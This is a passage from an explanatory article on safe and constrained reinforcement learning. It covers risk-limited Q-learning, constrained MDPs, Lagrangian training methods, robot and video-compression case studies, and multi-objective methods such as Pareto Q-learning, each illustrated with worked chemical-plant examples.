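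Here the agent judges an action by the risk under its current policy, but choosing the action changes the policy. This can cause oscillation even when the discount factors are equal. Lee and colleagues warn that, with some learning settings, the oscillation can look like ordinary noise. An experimenter who sees a slightly unsteady learning curve may not realise that there is no policy for the agent to settle on.

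In the later paper *Reinforcement Learning for MDPs with Constraints* (2006), Geibel avoided the mismatch by using one discount factor for both criteria. Geibel called applications with unequal discount factors relatively rare and very difficult to solve.

### The repair, and the penalty hidden in it

Geibel and Wysotzki had already suggested this remedy in 2005. The agent discounts the cost with the same γ as the reward and learns a discounted risk, ρ_γ. Learning then converges for each fixed ξ. In the hot plant example, the discounted risk of always running is about 0.047, so at ξ = 0.008 the policy scores 0.08 − 0.047 = 0.033. Running for a single hour also beats shutting down, and the controller keeps running instead of switching between the two.

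The true error risk of this policy is still 0.1. Discounted risk can never exceed error risk, and the gap grows the later the errors occur. An operator with a limit of 0.05 who checked only the discounted risk would accept a controller that blows up the plant in one run out of ten. Geibel and Wysotzki therefore propose learning with the discounted risk and keeping a separate, undiscounted estimate to decide when ξ is too large. This estimate needs a third table but no extra experience.

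*Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires a minimum probability of reaching a goal without entering an unsafe state, and learns a lower bound on that probability. If the lower bound meets the requirement, the true probability does too. Underestimating the chance of entering an unsafe state would give no such assurance, since the true chance could exceed the permitted limit.

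The repaired method is also closely related to the penalty that Geibel and Wysotzki wanted to avoid. For any ξ above 0, dividing the weighted score by ξ does not change which policy is best:

ξV − ρ_γ is greatest exactly when V − (1/ξ) · ρ_γ is greatest

The second expression is the value a policy would have if the agent received an extra reward of −1/ξ each time it left an error state. Because the agent must enter an error state before leaving it, this is a penalty for entering, applied one step late. At ξ = 0.008 the penalty is 125 tonnes. Raising ξ lowers the penalty. The starting point of ξ = 0 corresponds to an infinite penalty, but avoids the infinite rewards that would stop Q-learning from working.

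For a fixed weight, then, this is the obvious idea in different notation. Geibel and Wysotzki add the search, which largely answers their complaint that a designer cannot tell what probability of disaster a penalty will produce. The designer states the probability, and the algorithm finds a penalty to match. In the example with four policies, any penalty between about 1,111 and 15,000 tonnes selects Moderate, but the designer does not need to know this range beforehand. After each change of penalty, the algorithm continues from its existing tables instead of retraining, as a designer might.

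The method is a weaker answer to their moral objection that human lives should not be measured in units of yield. Nobody has to state how much yield a life is worth, but that value can still be inferred from the final weight. An operator who allows one explosion in 200 runs to gain 30 tonnes per run has accepted a trade-off between lives and product, though perhaps in a form that is easier to discuss with a regulator.

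García and Fernández, in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, classify the method as a weighted sum of return and risk rather than a constrained method. This describes how the agent chooses its actions but leaves out the limit that controls the weight. They also object that such methods transform the action values and so lose the true long-term utility of an action. That objection seems misplaced here, because Geibel and Wysotzki's agent keeps value and risk in separate tables and combines them only to choose an action, so a designer can still look up either number.

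### The grid world

Geibel and Wysotzki first tested the algorithm on a 6 × 6 grid in which some cells were error states and some were goals. The agent moved one cell at a time, and with probability 0.21 it slipped and did not make the move it had chosen. The risk limit ω was 0.13. A slip next to an error state can move the agent into it, so a careful agent takes detours. From some cells, the risk exceeds the limit even for the most careful agent.

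The minimum-risk policy had a mean value of 0.442 over the cells. The maximum-value policy reached 0.46 but left two more cells above the risk limit. The algorithm started from the minimum-risk policy and stopped at ξ = 0.64, which would amount to a penalty of about 1.6 for an error if the discount factors were equal.

The grid experiment shows that the search works as intended and stops before the additional cells become too dangerous. The test is not demanding, because the greatest possible value is only 4% above that of the least-risk policy, so a designer could have minimised risk and ignored the reward with little loss. The limit is more useful when reducing risk means giving up more value, as in the next experiment.

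### The feed tank

The second experiment uses a tank that feeds a distillation column, which separates a liquid mixture by boiling it and works best with a steady supply. Liquid enters the tank from other parts of the plant at a randomly varying rate, and the tank evens out the flow. The controller sets the tank's outflow at each of 16 steps. The ideal outflow is 0.8, and the controller loses reward in proportion to the squared deviation from it. A tank level below 0.25 or above 0.75 is an error state.

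The two aims conflict whenever the inflow is unusual. If a lot of liquid arrives, holding the outflow at 0.8 lets the tank fill up, but releasing more disturbs the column.

Li and colleagues had published a solution in 2002. They treated the task as an optimisation problem with a chance constraint, which required the level to stay within its range with probability at least p. This is the same as limiting the error risk to ω = 1 − p. Under certain assumptions about the model, they could calculate an optimal sequence of outflows. Their controller is open-loop, meaning that it sets the outflow at each step without using measurements of the tank level from the run.

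Geibel and Wysotzki trained a closed-loop controller, which could react to the level of the tank, and an open-loop controller like Li's. The table shows the squared deviation from the ideal outflow (lower is better) for two values of p.

| Controller | Sees the tank level | p = 0.8 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | no | 0.0123 | 0.0484 |
| Learner, open-loop | no | 0.0104 | 0.0622 |
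| Learner, closed-loop | yes | 0.00758 | 0.02 |

The closed-loop learner's deviation is 38% below that of Li's controller at p = 0.8 and 59% below at p = 0.9. Much of this advantage probably comes from feedback on the tank level, which lets the learner release a little more only in runs where the tank is filling up. Without that feedback, a controller has to guard against floods and shortages in every run.

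The fair comparison is between the two open-loop controllers. The learner's deviation was 15% lower than Li's at p = 0.8 and 29% higher at p = 0.9. The lower figure is a little suspicious. If Li's sequence was optimal for the problem as posed, no open-loop controller could beat it, so the two methods must have differed in their assumptions or in how they estimated the probabilities. The experiment shows that a learner without a model of the tank can come reasonably close to Li's result, and can easily use measurements that Li's method ignores. It does not show that learning finds better controls than optimisation when both have the same information.

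Lowering the tolerated chance of an error from 20% to 10% raises the squared deviation about fourfold for Li's controller, sixfold for the open-loop learner and 2.6-fold for the closed-loop one. An operator can use these figures to judge whether the extra safety is worth a less steady column.

The main argument for learning is that it still works when the assumptions behind the optimisation do not hold. Geibel and Wysotzki also applied their algorithm to the full version of the control problem, where the lowest error risk it reached was 0.062. It therefore found no policy for p = 0.95, which requires a risk of at most 0.05. Because the algorithm is a heuristic, this does not prove that no safer policy exists.

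### A return with no variance and a tank that overflows

The tank example also shows that a policy can risk an error state even when its return has no spread. A controller that always chooses an outflow of 0.8 never deviates from the ideal, so its return is 0 in every run, which is the highest return possible. Its worst case, its CVaR at any level and its exponential utility are also 0, and no other policy can do better on any of them. But the outflow does not depend on the tank's level, so the tank may overflow or run low.

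Geibel and Wysotzki varied κ, the setting from *Risk Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* that gives less weight to better-than-expected outcomes and more weight to worse-than-expected ones. This did not change the chance of reaching an error state. With a constant outflow of 0.8, every reward is exactly what the agent expected, so κ has nothing to reweight. More caution about the return only strengthens the case for a policy that is certain to get the best return.

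If the reward included a penalty for overflowing, the return would vary between runs, and a cautious κ would make the controller take the level into account. The experiment therefore provides little evidence against using κ to handle losses that the reward already contains. But the designer would then have to choose both the penalty and κ, and neither directly sets the chance of an overflow.

### What the algorithm cannot promise

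Geibel and Wysotzki describe their algorithm as a heuristic, with no guarantee in advance that it will find a good feasible policy. Taleghan and Dietterich make the same point, which they credit to Geramifard. The algorithm also looks only for deterministic policies, and even among these, raising ξ can skip the best one within the risk limit.

Restricting the choice to deterministic policies can reduce the plant's output. If the operator tolerates one explosion in 1,000 runs, Cautious is the only one of the four policies that meets the limit, and it produces 50 tonnes per run. The coin toss between Cautious and Moderate would also meet the limit and would produce an average of 65 tonnes.

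The timing of the coin toss can matter. Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives*, describe an agent that can either wait or leave its starting state. If it leaves, it is equally likely to reach the target or end up in danger, and it must avoid the danger with probability at least 0.9. Its best option is to leave in 20% of runs, which gives a 10% chance of success and a 10% chance of danger. A deterministic stationary policy can't do this, because it either always leaves or never does. A policy that tosses a coin at every step also fails, because the agent eventually leaves. The agent has to toss the coin once, before the run, and keep to the result.

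Wagner and colleagues showed that a mixture of two deterministic stationary policies is always enough when the aim is to reach a target and the limit is on the probability of entering a set of unsafe states. They also gave a guarantee on the number of samples needed, which the 2005 algorithm lacks. To get within ε of the best policy and of the limit, their method needs about B/ε² samples for each state and action, up to constant and logarithmic factors, where B bounds the average time a run takes to settle into the states where it will remain. For B = 50 and ε = 0.01, this is roughly 500,000 samples, and halving ε quadruples the number. They proved that no method can succeed with substantially fewer samples.

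These results assume a simulator that the agent can query for any state and action. They also concern two undiscounted probabilities, so they do not cover Geibel's original combination of a discounted value and an undiscounted risk.

Other methods obtain guarantees by changing what the agent knows or how far it looks ahead. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes that the agent knows the safety-relevant part of the system's behaviour. This lets the agent avoid unsafe states with at least the required probability throughout training, while it learns to earn reward. *RECREG* learns to estimate each action's risk over a fixed number of steps and allows an action only if the estimate is within the current threshold. Under its convergence theorem, with probability 1, the Q-values settle on the best behaviour that the restrictions permit and the final policy meets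 the safety requirement.

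## The view that safety is a budget on accumulated cost

Many of the things an operator wants to limit build up over a run, such as the coolant a plant uses, the battery energy a robot uses or the number of minor collisions, whereas an explosion happens at most once. In a constrained MDP (CMDP), the designer sets a maximum total for each accumulated cost, and the agent earns as much reward as it can within those limits.

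Their main argument is that designers know what limit to set on a cost better than they know how to weigh it against reward. An engineer can read a battery's capacity off its data sheet, but would struggle to say how much reward a joule is worth. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) argue that choosing such weights can be as hard as the learning problem. In *ECO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found limits easier to tune than weights when they trained a small humanoid robot to walk.

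### The constrained MDP

A CMDP is an MDP with one or more cost signals and a limit for each. With one cost, the task is to

maximise V = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

subject to C = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

Each additional cost adds another line like the second. Researchers usually cite Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* for the theory. Because d limits only the average cost, individual runs may exceed it. The expectation E also averages over starting states, so a policy may exceed the limit from some of them if it stays well below it from the others. Geibel and Wysotzki's limit is stricter because it must hold from every starting state.

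Gu, Yang and colleagues, in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list two other ways to limit accumulated cost. A designer can limit the average cost per step, which suits an industrial plant that runs continuously, or require that a run's total cost stay below the limit with at least a specified probability.

A new version of the chemical plant example illustrates the problem. Each hour, the raw material is equally likely to be pure or impure, regardless of what the controller does. The controller chooses gentle or strong heating.

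| Material | Heating | Yield (tonnes) | Coolant (m³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | gentle | 6 | 1 |
| Pure | strong | 12 | 4 |
| Impure | gentle | 4 | 1 |
| Impure | strong | 8 | 5 |

Both totals are discounted by a factor of 0.9 per hour, so an endless run counts as 10 hours, of which 5 have pure material. The limit on coolant is 30 m³. Heating gently all the time yields 50 tonnes and uses 10 m³. Heating strongly all the time yields 100 tonnes but uses 45 m³. Heating strongly only when the material is pure yields 80 tonnes and uses 25 m³, which leaves 5 m³ unused. No other stationary deterministic policy within the limit yields more.

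### Counting visits instead of choosing actions

In most MDPs, a change to the policy in one state also changes how often the agent reaches the other states. The value is therefore a complicated function of the action probabilities, and an optimiser that works on them directly can get stuck. The usual way around this is to describe a policy by its occupancy measure, which records how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there:

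x(s, a) = the sum over all steps t of γ^t · P(the agent is in s and takes a at step t)

Value and cost are now simple sums over all pairs of state and action:

V = Σ x(s, a) · r(s, a)  and  C = Σ x(s, a) · c(s, a)

Not every table of numbers describes a policy that the agent could follow. The entries must not be negative, and the visits to each state must equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals from elsewhere:

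Σₐ x(s, a) = P(a run starts in s) + γ · Σ x(s′, a′) · P(s | s′, a′)

where the last sum runs over all previous states s′ and actions a′. Any table that satisfies these conditions belongs to some stationary policy. To recover that policy, one divides x(s, a) by the total for state s, which gives the probability of action a there.

The objective, the balance equations and the limit are all linear in x, so the CMDP is a linear program, which standard software can solve exactly. For the plant, the four variables are the discounted hours of gentle and strong heating with each material. The hours must add up to 5 for each material. The solution is to heat pure material strongly for all 5 hours, and to heat impure material strongly for 1.25 hours and gently for 3.75 hours. This yields 85 tonnes and uses exactly 30 m³.

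Based on the table, strong heating yields 2 extra tonnes per extra cubic metre of coolant when the material is pure, but only 1 when it is impure. The controller therefore uses its coolant on pure material first. The remaining 5 m³ is enough for 1.25 hours of strong heating with impure material, at 4 extra m³ an hour.

### One coin toss is enough

The solution gives a policy that heats strongly whenever the material is pure, and with probability 0.25 when it is impure. It randomises in only one state, between two actions. Feinberg and Shwartz proved in the 1990s that a similar optimal policy exists for any CMDP with one limit, the same discount factor for reward and cost, and a fixed starting state or distribution, as long as some policy meets the limit. This optimal policy is stationary and randomises in at most one state, between two actions. With several limits, the optimal policy needs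 at most one additional action per limit.

For finite problems, one can see why by counting. If a linear program has a solution, it has one with no more non-zero entries than constraints, not counting the constraints that entries cannot be negative. A plant with 1,000 states has 1,000 balance equations and one limit, so at most 1,001 entries need to be non-zero. If the agent visits every state, each state needs at least one non-zero entry, so at most one state can have a second.

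If reward and cost have different discount factors, each needs its own table of visit counts instead of the shared table x. The best policy also depends on the starting state, because the budget applies to the cost accumulated from there. If the plant always starts with pure material, the best probability of strong heating with impure material falls from 0.25 to about 0.19. If it always starts with impure material, the probability rises to about 0.30. In an ordinary MDP, by contrast, one policy is best from every starting state.

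### Adjusting a price until the agent meets the limit

The linear program needs the plant's transition probabilities and one variable for every pair of state and action. A robot with cameras and a dozen joints has far too many states for this, so researchers train a neural network to choose the actions and usually enforce the limit with a Lagrange multiplier λ, a price per unit of cost. The multiplier turns the two criteria into a single score:

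L = V − λ · (C − d)

OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the documentation for a software library, describes the training as a loop. The agent acts for a while and records its rewards and costs. It then adjusts its policy to increase reward minus λ times cost. Finally, it updates the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (C − d))

Here η is the learning rate for λ, which rises when the agent's accumulated cost is above d, falls when it is below d, and never drops below zero.

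The next table shows the plant over four updates, starting from λ = 0 with η = 0.06. For simplicity, the controller finds the best policy for the current λ before each update.

| Update | λ before | Strong heating | Coolant (m³) | λ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | always | 45 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.9 | always | 45 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 1.8 | only with pure material | 25 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | only with pure material | 25 | 1.2 |

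A fifth update brings λ back to 0.9, and the last four steps then repeat forever. In every cycle the controller uses 45 m³ once and 25 m³ three times, so its average use is exactly 30 m³. Its average yield is 85 tonnes, the same as the linear program's. But the controller never settles on a policy that uses 30 m³. If training stops just after an update that used 45 m³, the operator gets a controller that exceeds the limit by 50%.

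A neural network changes its policy in small steps and can choose its actions at random, so real training curves are smoother than this, but λ still tends to lag behind the cost, and the learning rate η affects how badly. With η = 0.3, the first update would raise λ to 4.5. The controller would then heat gently all the time, λ would drop back to 0, and coolant use would keep jumping between 45 and 10 m³. With η = 0.001, the controller would exceed the limit for the first 67 rounds. OmniSafe warns of both problems. But when Huang and colleagues tried rates of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 for their walking robot, energy use ended up near the limit each time.

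The multiplier λ is the inverse of Geibel and Wysotzki's weight ξ, but the two searches usually start from opposite ends. Theirs starts with the safest policy, whereas a Lagrangian learner that starts at λ = 0 ignores the cost at first and begins to reduce it only after exceeding the limit. Exceeding the limit during training matters much more in a real plant than in a simulator.

The final value of λ can help the operator judge whether the coolant limit is set well. At the plant's optimum λ is 1, so one more cubic metre of coolant would allow one more tonne of product. If a cubic metre of coolant costs less than a tonne of product is worth, the limit is probably too tight.

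### Variants of the method

Most of the well-known alternatives date from 2017 to 2021. They differ mainly in how they respond when the cost approaches or passes the limit.

At each update, constrained policy optimisation, which Achiam and colleagues published in 2017, considers only policies within a trust region, close to the current one. It does not carry a Lagrange multiplier over from one update to the next. Over such a short distance, a straight line approximates the cost well. Suppose the controller heats strongly with impure material 15% of the time and uses 28 m³. If each extra percentage point adds an estimated 0.2 m³, the update may raise the probability to at most 25%, where predicted use reaches the limit of 30 m³. The method aims to respect the limit after every update, not only at the end of training, but an update can still exceed it if the estimated slope is wrong.

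Reward-constrained policy optimisation (Tessler and colleagues, 2018) keeps the Lagrange multiplier λ and subtracts λ times the cost from the reward at every step. The agent learns one value function for this penalised reward, whereas other Lagrangian methods often learn separate value functions for reward and cost. The multiplier changes more slowly than the policy, so the policy has time to adapt to each change.

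Stooke and colleagues (2020) borrowed PID control, a standard technique that engineers use in thermostats and cruise control. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, explain the connection. Under the ordinary rule, λ is proportional to the running total of past overspending, which engineers call integral control. Such a total reacts late. PID control adds a term for the current excess and another for how fast the cost is changing:

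λ = max(0, K_P · (C − d) + K_I · (sum of past excesses) + K_D · (latest change in C))

If coolant use rises from 24 to 28 m³, the ordinary rule still lowers the Lagrange multiplier, because 28 is below the limit of 30. With K_D = 0.1, the derivative term adds 0.4 to the multiplier before coolant use reaches the limit. However, the designer must choose three constants instead of one learning rate, and Zhang and colleagues object that good values for one task often do poorly on another. Their method also estimates the disturbances that affect the cost, and it replaces the fixed limit with one that starts at the agent's current cost and gradually tightens towards d.

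*PPO-EAL* (2026) adds a penalty of (β/2) times the square of the excess to the usual score. This raises the effective multiplier from λ to λ + β times the excess whenever the agent is over the limit. With β = 0.05 and a limit of 30 m³, a controller that uses 45 m³ immediately raises the multiplier by 0.75 tonnes per cubic metre, and the increase disappears when it returns to 30 m³. The added penalty is therefore similar to the K_P term of PID control.

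Constraint-rectified policy optimisation takes a step that increases reward when the agent meets every limit. When the agent exceeds a limit, the method takes a step that reduces that cost and ignores the reward, so it needs no Lagrange multiplier. Huang and colleagues found that this method could meet their limits but trained unsteadily, probably because it kept switching between the two goals.

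These methods now serve mostly as baselines for newer ones, and the simplest, PPO-Lagrangian, has lasted best. It adds the rule above for adjusting the multiplier λ to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular training algorithm that keeps each policy update small. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) uses it as a baseline, together with a Lagrangian version of another algorithm, TD3. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) compares its method with PPO-Lagrangian, reward-constrained policy optimisation and a relative of constrained policy optimisation that projects each new policy back towards the limit. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) uses multi-agent versions of PPO-Lagrangian and constrained policy optimisation. Zhang and colleagues compare their method with PID control, and Huang and colleagues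 test the alternating method. Some researchers still keep λ fixed, as in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026), which leaves the adaptive methods to future work.

### A humanoid robot with an energy budget

Huang and colleagues applied PPO-Lagrangian to BRUCE, a humanoid robot 70 cm tall that weighs 4.8 kg. The reward included terms for following the commanded speed and staying upright. One limit capped the leg motors' energy use at 60 joules per 24 seconds of walking at 0.1 metres per second, an average of 2.5 watts. A second limit kept the gait symmetrical. Both Lagrange multipliers started at zero. After about ten hours of training in a simulator, the researchers transferred the policy to the real robot.

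They compared it with an ordinary PPO controller, whose reward included an energy penalty, and with a conventional controller that plans ahead using a model of the robot. In a real-world test of ten ten-second runs, all three walked at about 0.12 metres per second. The constrained controller used 1.75 watts on average, well within its limit, while the PPO controller used 3.91 and the conventional one 9.12. The constrained controller had learned to walk with straighter knees and lighter steps, although the reward had no term for straighter knees.

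In their comparison with PPO, Huang and colleagues tried nine weights for the energy penalty. The low weights did not save energy, and the high ones made the robot fall. They did not know the right limit in advance either, so after seeing that the PPO controller used about 100 joules, they tried limits of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. They chose 60 as the best compromise between low energy use and stable walking. Each attempt took about four hours. They also raised the limit to 70 and 80 joules for faster walking. Limits are easier to search over than weights because joules have a clear meaning and anyone can check whether the robot has kept to the limit. The case for limits is stronger when something external, such as a battery or a regulation, sets the number, because no search is needed.

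The controller sometimes exceeded its budget outside the simulator it was trained in. In a second simulator, it used 3.51 watts at 0.2 metres per second, above the limit of 3.3. With five limits instead of two, the robot stayed on its feet for less time, and no method met the limit on collisions between the robot's own body parts.

Kordos, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *LoComposition*, compare limits and penalties more directly. They trained a four-legged robot with limits on the torque, speed and acceleration of its joints, among other things, and another version with the same limits written as penalties in the reward. In simulation, the first broke its most frequently broken limit in 0.5% of time steps and the second in 1.9%. Only one of the three penalty weights they tried produced a stable trot. But their limits apply at every moment, not to an accumulated total. When the robot exceeds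 one, the training algorithm treats the run as if it might end there, with a probability that grows with the excess, which lowers the expected future reward.

### Where a single price does not work

If the plant's coolant limit falls from 30 to 20 m³, the right λ rises from 1 to 2 tonnes per cubic metre, so a controller that must work under many limits cannot use a single λ. Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues ran into this problem in *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression* (2022). They trained DeepMind's MuZero to choose how heavily to compress each frame of a video so as to maximise picture quality while keeping the bitrate below a target. They formulated this as a CMDP and first tried the Lagrangian method, which was hard to tune and gave poor results because a video of a person talking and one of a football match need different values of λ even for the same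 target.

They let the program compete with its own past results on the same video and target. If either its recent average or its new attempt exceeded the target, it won by overshooting less than that average. If both were within the target, it won by achieving better quality. The return was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, so the program needed no weight for trading overshoot against quality. In tests on 3,062 clips at nine targets each, it exceeded the target in 20% of cases, compared with 64% for the standard encoder. A modified version reduced this to 16% and made files about 6% smaller at equal quality. DeepMind (2022) reported an average saving of 4% after YouTube began using the system for part of its live traffic.

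Other engineers state explicit limits but still enforce them with fixed penalties. Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV*, used reinforcement learning to plan how to shut down the plasma in a Swiss fusion device without losing control of it. They set limits on the plasma's density and several other quantities. Whenever the simulated chance of crossing a limit exceeded 5%, the learner received a fixed penalty, with a coefficient of 1,000 for the softer limits and 50,000 for the hard ones. The operators then ran the planned sequences on the real machine, and all four attempts on the final day brought the current below its target. A very large penalty can work well when the aim is to stay away from a boundary. It is less suitable for a budget that the agent should use in full, like the plant's 30 m³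 of coolant, because the designer would have to guess the right coefficient.

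## The view that all the best trade-offs should be learned before choosing

Huang and colleagues chose the 60-joule limit for their walking robot only after training it under five different limits and comparing the results. Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning think many decisions should be made this way, because people often cannot say which limit or weight they want until they see what they would have to give up for each.

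Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A practical guide to multi-objective reinforcement learning and planning*, criticise the usual alternative, in which an engineer tunes a single reward by trial and error. The engineer stops at the first acceptable policy and may never see a much better one. This seems to have happened with a vehicle clutch that should engage quickly and smoothly. One study used a single reward and got acceptable results, but a later study tried several ways of scoring the two aims and found better policies. In another example, a reservoir generates electricity and supplies farmers but may flood. The engineer ends up deciding how much flood risk to accept in return for electricity, which Hayes and colleagues think the government should decide. If the government later changes its mind, someone has to retrain the agent.

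A single score also makes decisions hard to question. Suppose a robot breaks a vase and its owner asks why it did not swerve. With only one score, the robot can report only that swerving would have scored 3.451 points less. If it kept its objectives separate, it could report that swerving would almost certainly have saved the vase but raised the chance of hitting the dog by 0.5%. The owner could then dispute either the estimate or the priority. This advantage requires separate estimates but not a whole front. Geibel and Wysotzki's agent, which has one table for value and another for risk, could give the same kind of answer.

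### Three situations in which one score is not enough

Not everyone agrees that problems with several aims need special methods. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that any goal can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single reward. In reply, *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2013) describes three situations in which reducing a problem to one score is impossible, infeasible or undesirable.

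Several aims cannot be combined into a single reward before learning if nobody yet knows how to weight them. For example, a public transport operator may want to keep both journey times and pollution low. Economists can put a price on commuters' lost time, and the operator must buy credits for its pollution, so both can be measured in money. But the price of credits changes constantly, and the system may be too complex to compute a new plan every day. The operator can instead prepare a set of plans that contains a best one for every possible credit price, and look up the right plan each morning.

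Choosing weights before learning is infeasible if people cannot state their weights at all. A new train line might make the system more efficient but spoil a beautiful view, and the committee members deciding on it may disagree about what the view is worth. The fall in nearby house prices could provide an estimate. Roijers and colleagues respond that setting weights forces people to judge hypothetical trade-offs, which can be much harder than choosing between actual alternatives. For this reason, decision analysts usually present the alternatives before they ask about preferences.

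Combining the objectives into one score before learning can be undesirable even when the scoring rule is known, if the rule is not a weighted sum. Suppose a city judges its transport plan by whichever of two districts fares worse, and the agent can add either 4 points to each district or 5 points to the second district alone. If the totals so far are (5, 0), the second option is better because it leads to (5, 5) instead of (9, 4). If the totals are (3, 3), the first is better because it leads to (7, 7) instead of (3, 8). As with static CVaR, the best action depends on the past, so the state has to include the running totals, which makes the problem much larger.

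### One policy or many

If the operator already knows how to judge the trade-offs, a single-policy method is enough. It takes the preference as weights, a limit or a ranking, and returns one policy to match. If the preference will become clear only later, the operator needs a multi-policy method, which returns a set of policies to choose from.

The simplest multi-policy method runs a single-policy method many times with different weights. This can take a lot of experience, although an agent that can learn about one policy from data gathered by another can reuse the same data for all the policies. The method can also miss part of the front if the score is a weighted sum. In a recent dissertation, Ropke (2026) develops this approach further, using decomposition to extend established single-objective methods so that they learn the Pareto front.

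### A minimum first, then a ranking

Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári (1998), in *Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning*, developed an influential single-policy method. They illustrate it with Leibniz's ass, a hungry animal that stands midway between two plates of food. If the ass walks to one plate, a thief may take the other, so the greedy animal never moves and starves. They score its policies on two criteria, the food it eats and the number of plates stolen, and count any food above the minimum it needs to survive as exactly that minimum. The ass compares policies by food first and uses stolen plates only to break ties. All policies that keep it alive tie on food, so it chooses the one that loses the fewest plates.

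This method is known as thresholded lexicographic ordering. A lexicographic ordering compares criteria one at a time in a fixed order, as a dictionary sorts words by first letter, then by second. The threshold lets the ranking express a limit. If the chemical plant's limit is five explosions per thousand runs, Cautious, Moderate and Erratic count as equally safe, and Moderate ranks first because of its yield. Without the threshold, Cautious would rank first, because even the smallest difference in safety would outweigh any difference in yield. If even the safest policy causes seven explosions per thousand runs, the constrained problem has no solution, but the ranking still selects that policy.

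Such a ranking is difficult to learn step by step. Gábor and colleagues apply the cap in every state and acknowledge that this can lose the best policy. Suppose the ass needs 10 units of food, and a path leads with equal chance to 20 units or to none. The average is 10, which is enough. With the cap, however, the 20 counts as 10, so the average falls to 5 and the ass rejects the path. This error is on the safe side, because any policy that passes the capped test provides the minimum on average. In the current text of the paper, which dates from 2004, Gábor and colleagues thank Peter Geibel for pointing out a problem with how the original version converted the limit.

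A more serious failure can occur when the limited quantity builds up during the run. Suppose a plant may use at most 5 m³ of coolant. Starting it uses 3, and the controller then chooses between strong heating, which uses another 4, and gentle heating, which uses another 1. Its Q-values cover only the coolant it has yet to use. Both 4 and 1 are below 5, so it heats strongly and uses 7 m³ in total. Roijers and colleagues describe two remedies that Geibel proposed in 2006. The controller can add the coolant already used before comparing the options, but then it may never settle on a policy. Or it can include the running total in the state, which leads to the correct policy but slows learning.

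Gábor and colleagues tested their approach on noughts and crosses, with avoiding defeat as the first criterion and finishing quickly as the second. After training against a random opponent, the two-criterion learner avoided defeat in every reachable game, while one with only the first criterion did so in 74%. But the advantage came mostly from exploration, because the second criterion made untried moves look attractive. When they gave the one-criterion learner a standard exploration strategy, it did about as well.

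### Learning a set of policies at once

Pareto Q-learning learns many policies in a single run. Van Moffaert and Nowé (2014), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning using Sets of Pareto Dominating Policies*, replaced each number in the Q-table with a set of vectors. Each vector lists the expected return on every objective for one trade-off that is still available after the action. When the agent takes an action, it does the following:

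1. It observes a reward vector and the next state.
2. It updates its average of the immediate rewards for that state and action.
3. It collects the vectors of all actions in the next state, deletes the dominated ones and stores the rest.

To get the set for the original action, the agent multiplies each stored vector by γ and adds the average immediate reward.

In Van Moffaert and Nowé's small example, the first action earns (0.2, 0) and leads to a state with three ways to end the run, worth (0.9, 0.5), (2.0, 0.4) and (0, 0.6). None of these dominates another, so with γ = 1 the first action's set is (1.1, 0.5), (2.2, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.6).

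The agent stores immediate and future rewards separately because its sets of vectors keep changing as it learns. Ordinary Q-learning moves an old number towards a new one. To update a set the same way, the agent would have to match each old vector to a new one, and some would have no match.

The separate storage also helps the agent carry out the user's choice. If the user picks (2.2, 0.4), the agent takes the first action, subtracts its reward of (0.2, 0), and then looks for an action that offers (2.0, 0.4). The agent has to track this remainder because actions that are undominated in each state can add up to a dominated total. For example, if two successive states both offer (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10), then (4, 4) is undominated in each, but choosing it twice gives (8, 8), whereas (10, 0) followed by (0, 10) gives (10, 10).

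Van Moffaert and Nowé tested Pareto Q-learning on Deep Sea Treasure, a standard test problem in which a submarine can find larger treasures by travelling further. The problem has ten Pareto-optimal policies. A learner that used ten different weighted sums found only two, the ones that reach the nearest and furthest treasures. Pareto Q-learning was slower at first, but its best version found all ten. The algorithm applies only to tasks that end, and Van Moffaert and Nowé argue that it converges but give no formal proof.

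### Scoring an approximate front

Researchers often use hypervolume to measure how good an approximate front is. They choose a reference point that is worse than the policies they want to count, then measure the size of the region between that point and the front. With two objectives, the hypervolume is an area.

For the plant, let the reference point be 0 tonnes and 25 explosions per thousand runs. Cautious is better than this by 50 tonnes and 25 explosions, Moderate by 80 and 23, and Aggressive by 100 and 5. Each policy covers a rectangle, and the rectangles overlap, so one adds up the area in slices:

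50 × 25 + (80 − 50) × 23 + (100 − 80) × 5 = 1,250 + 690 + 100 = 2,040

Adding Erratic changes nothing, because its rectangle lies inside Moderate's. Removing Moderate reduces the area to 1,500.

The result depends heavily on the reference point. Van Moffaert and Nowé recommend a pessimistic one, with the worst possible value for each objective. For the plant, this means 0 tonnes and 1,000 explosions per thousand runs, which gives a total area of 99,540. A learner that misses Moderate, the policy many operators would want, now scores 99.5% of the maximum, while one that misses Aggressive, the most dangerous policy, scores only 80%.

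### Separate objectives as a safety measure

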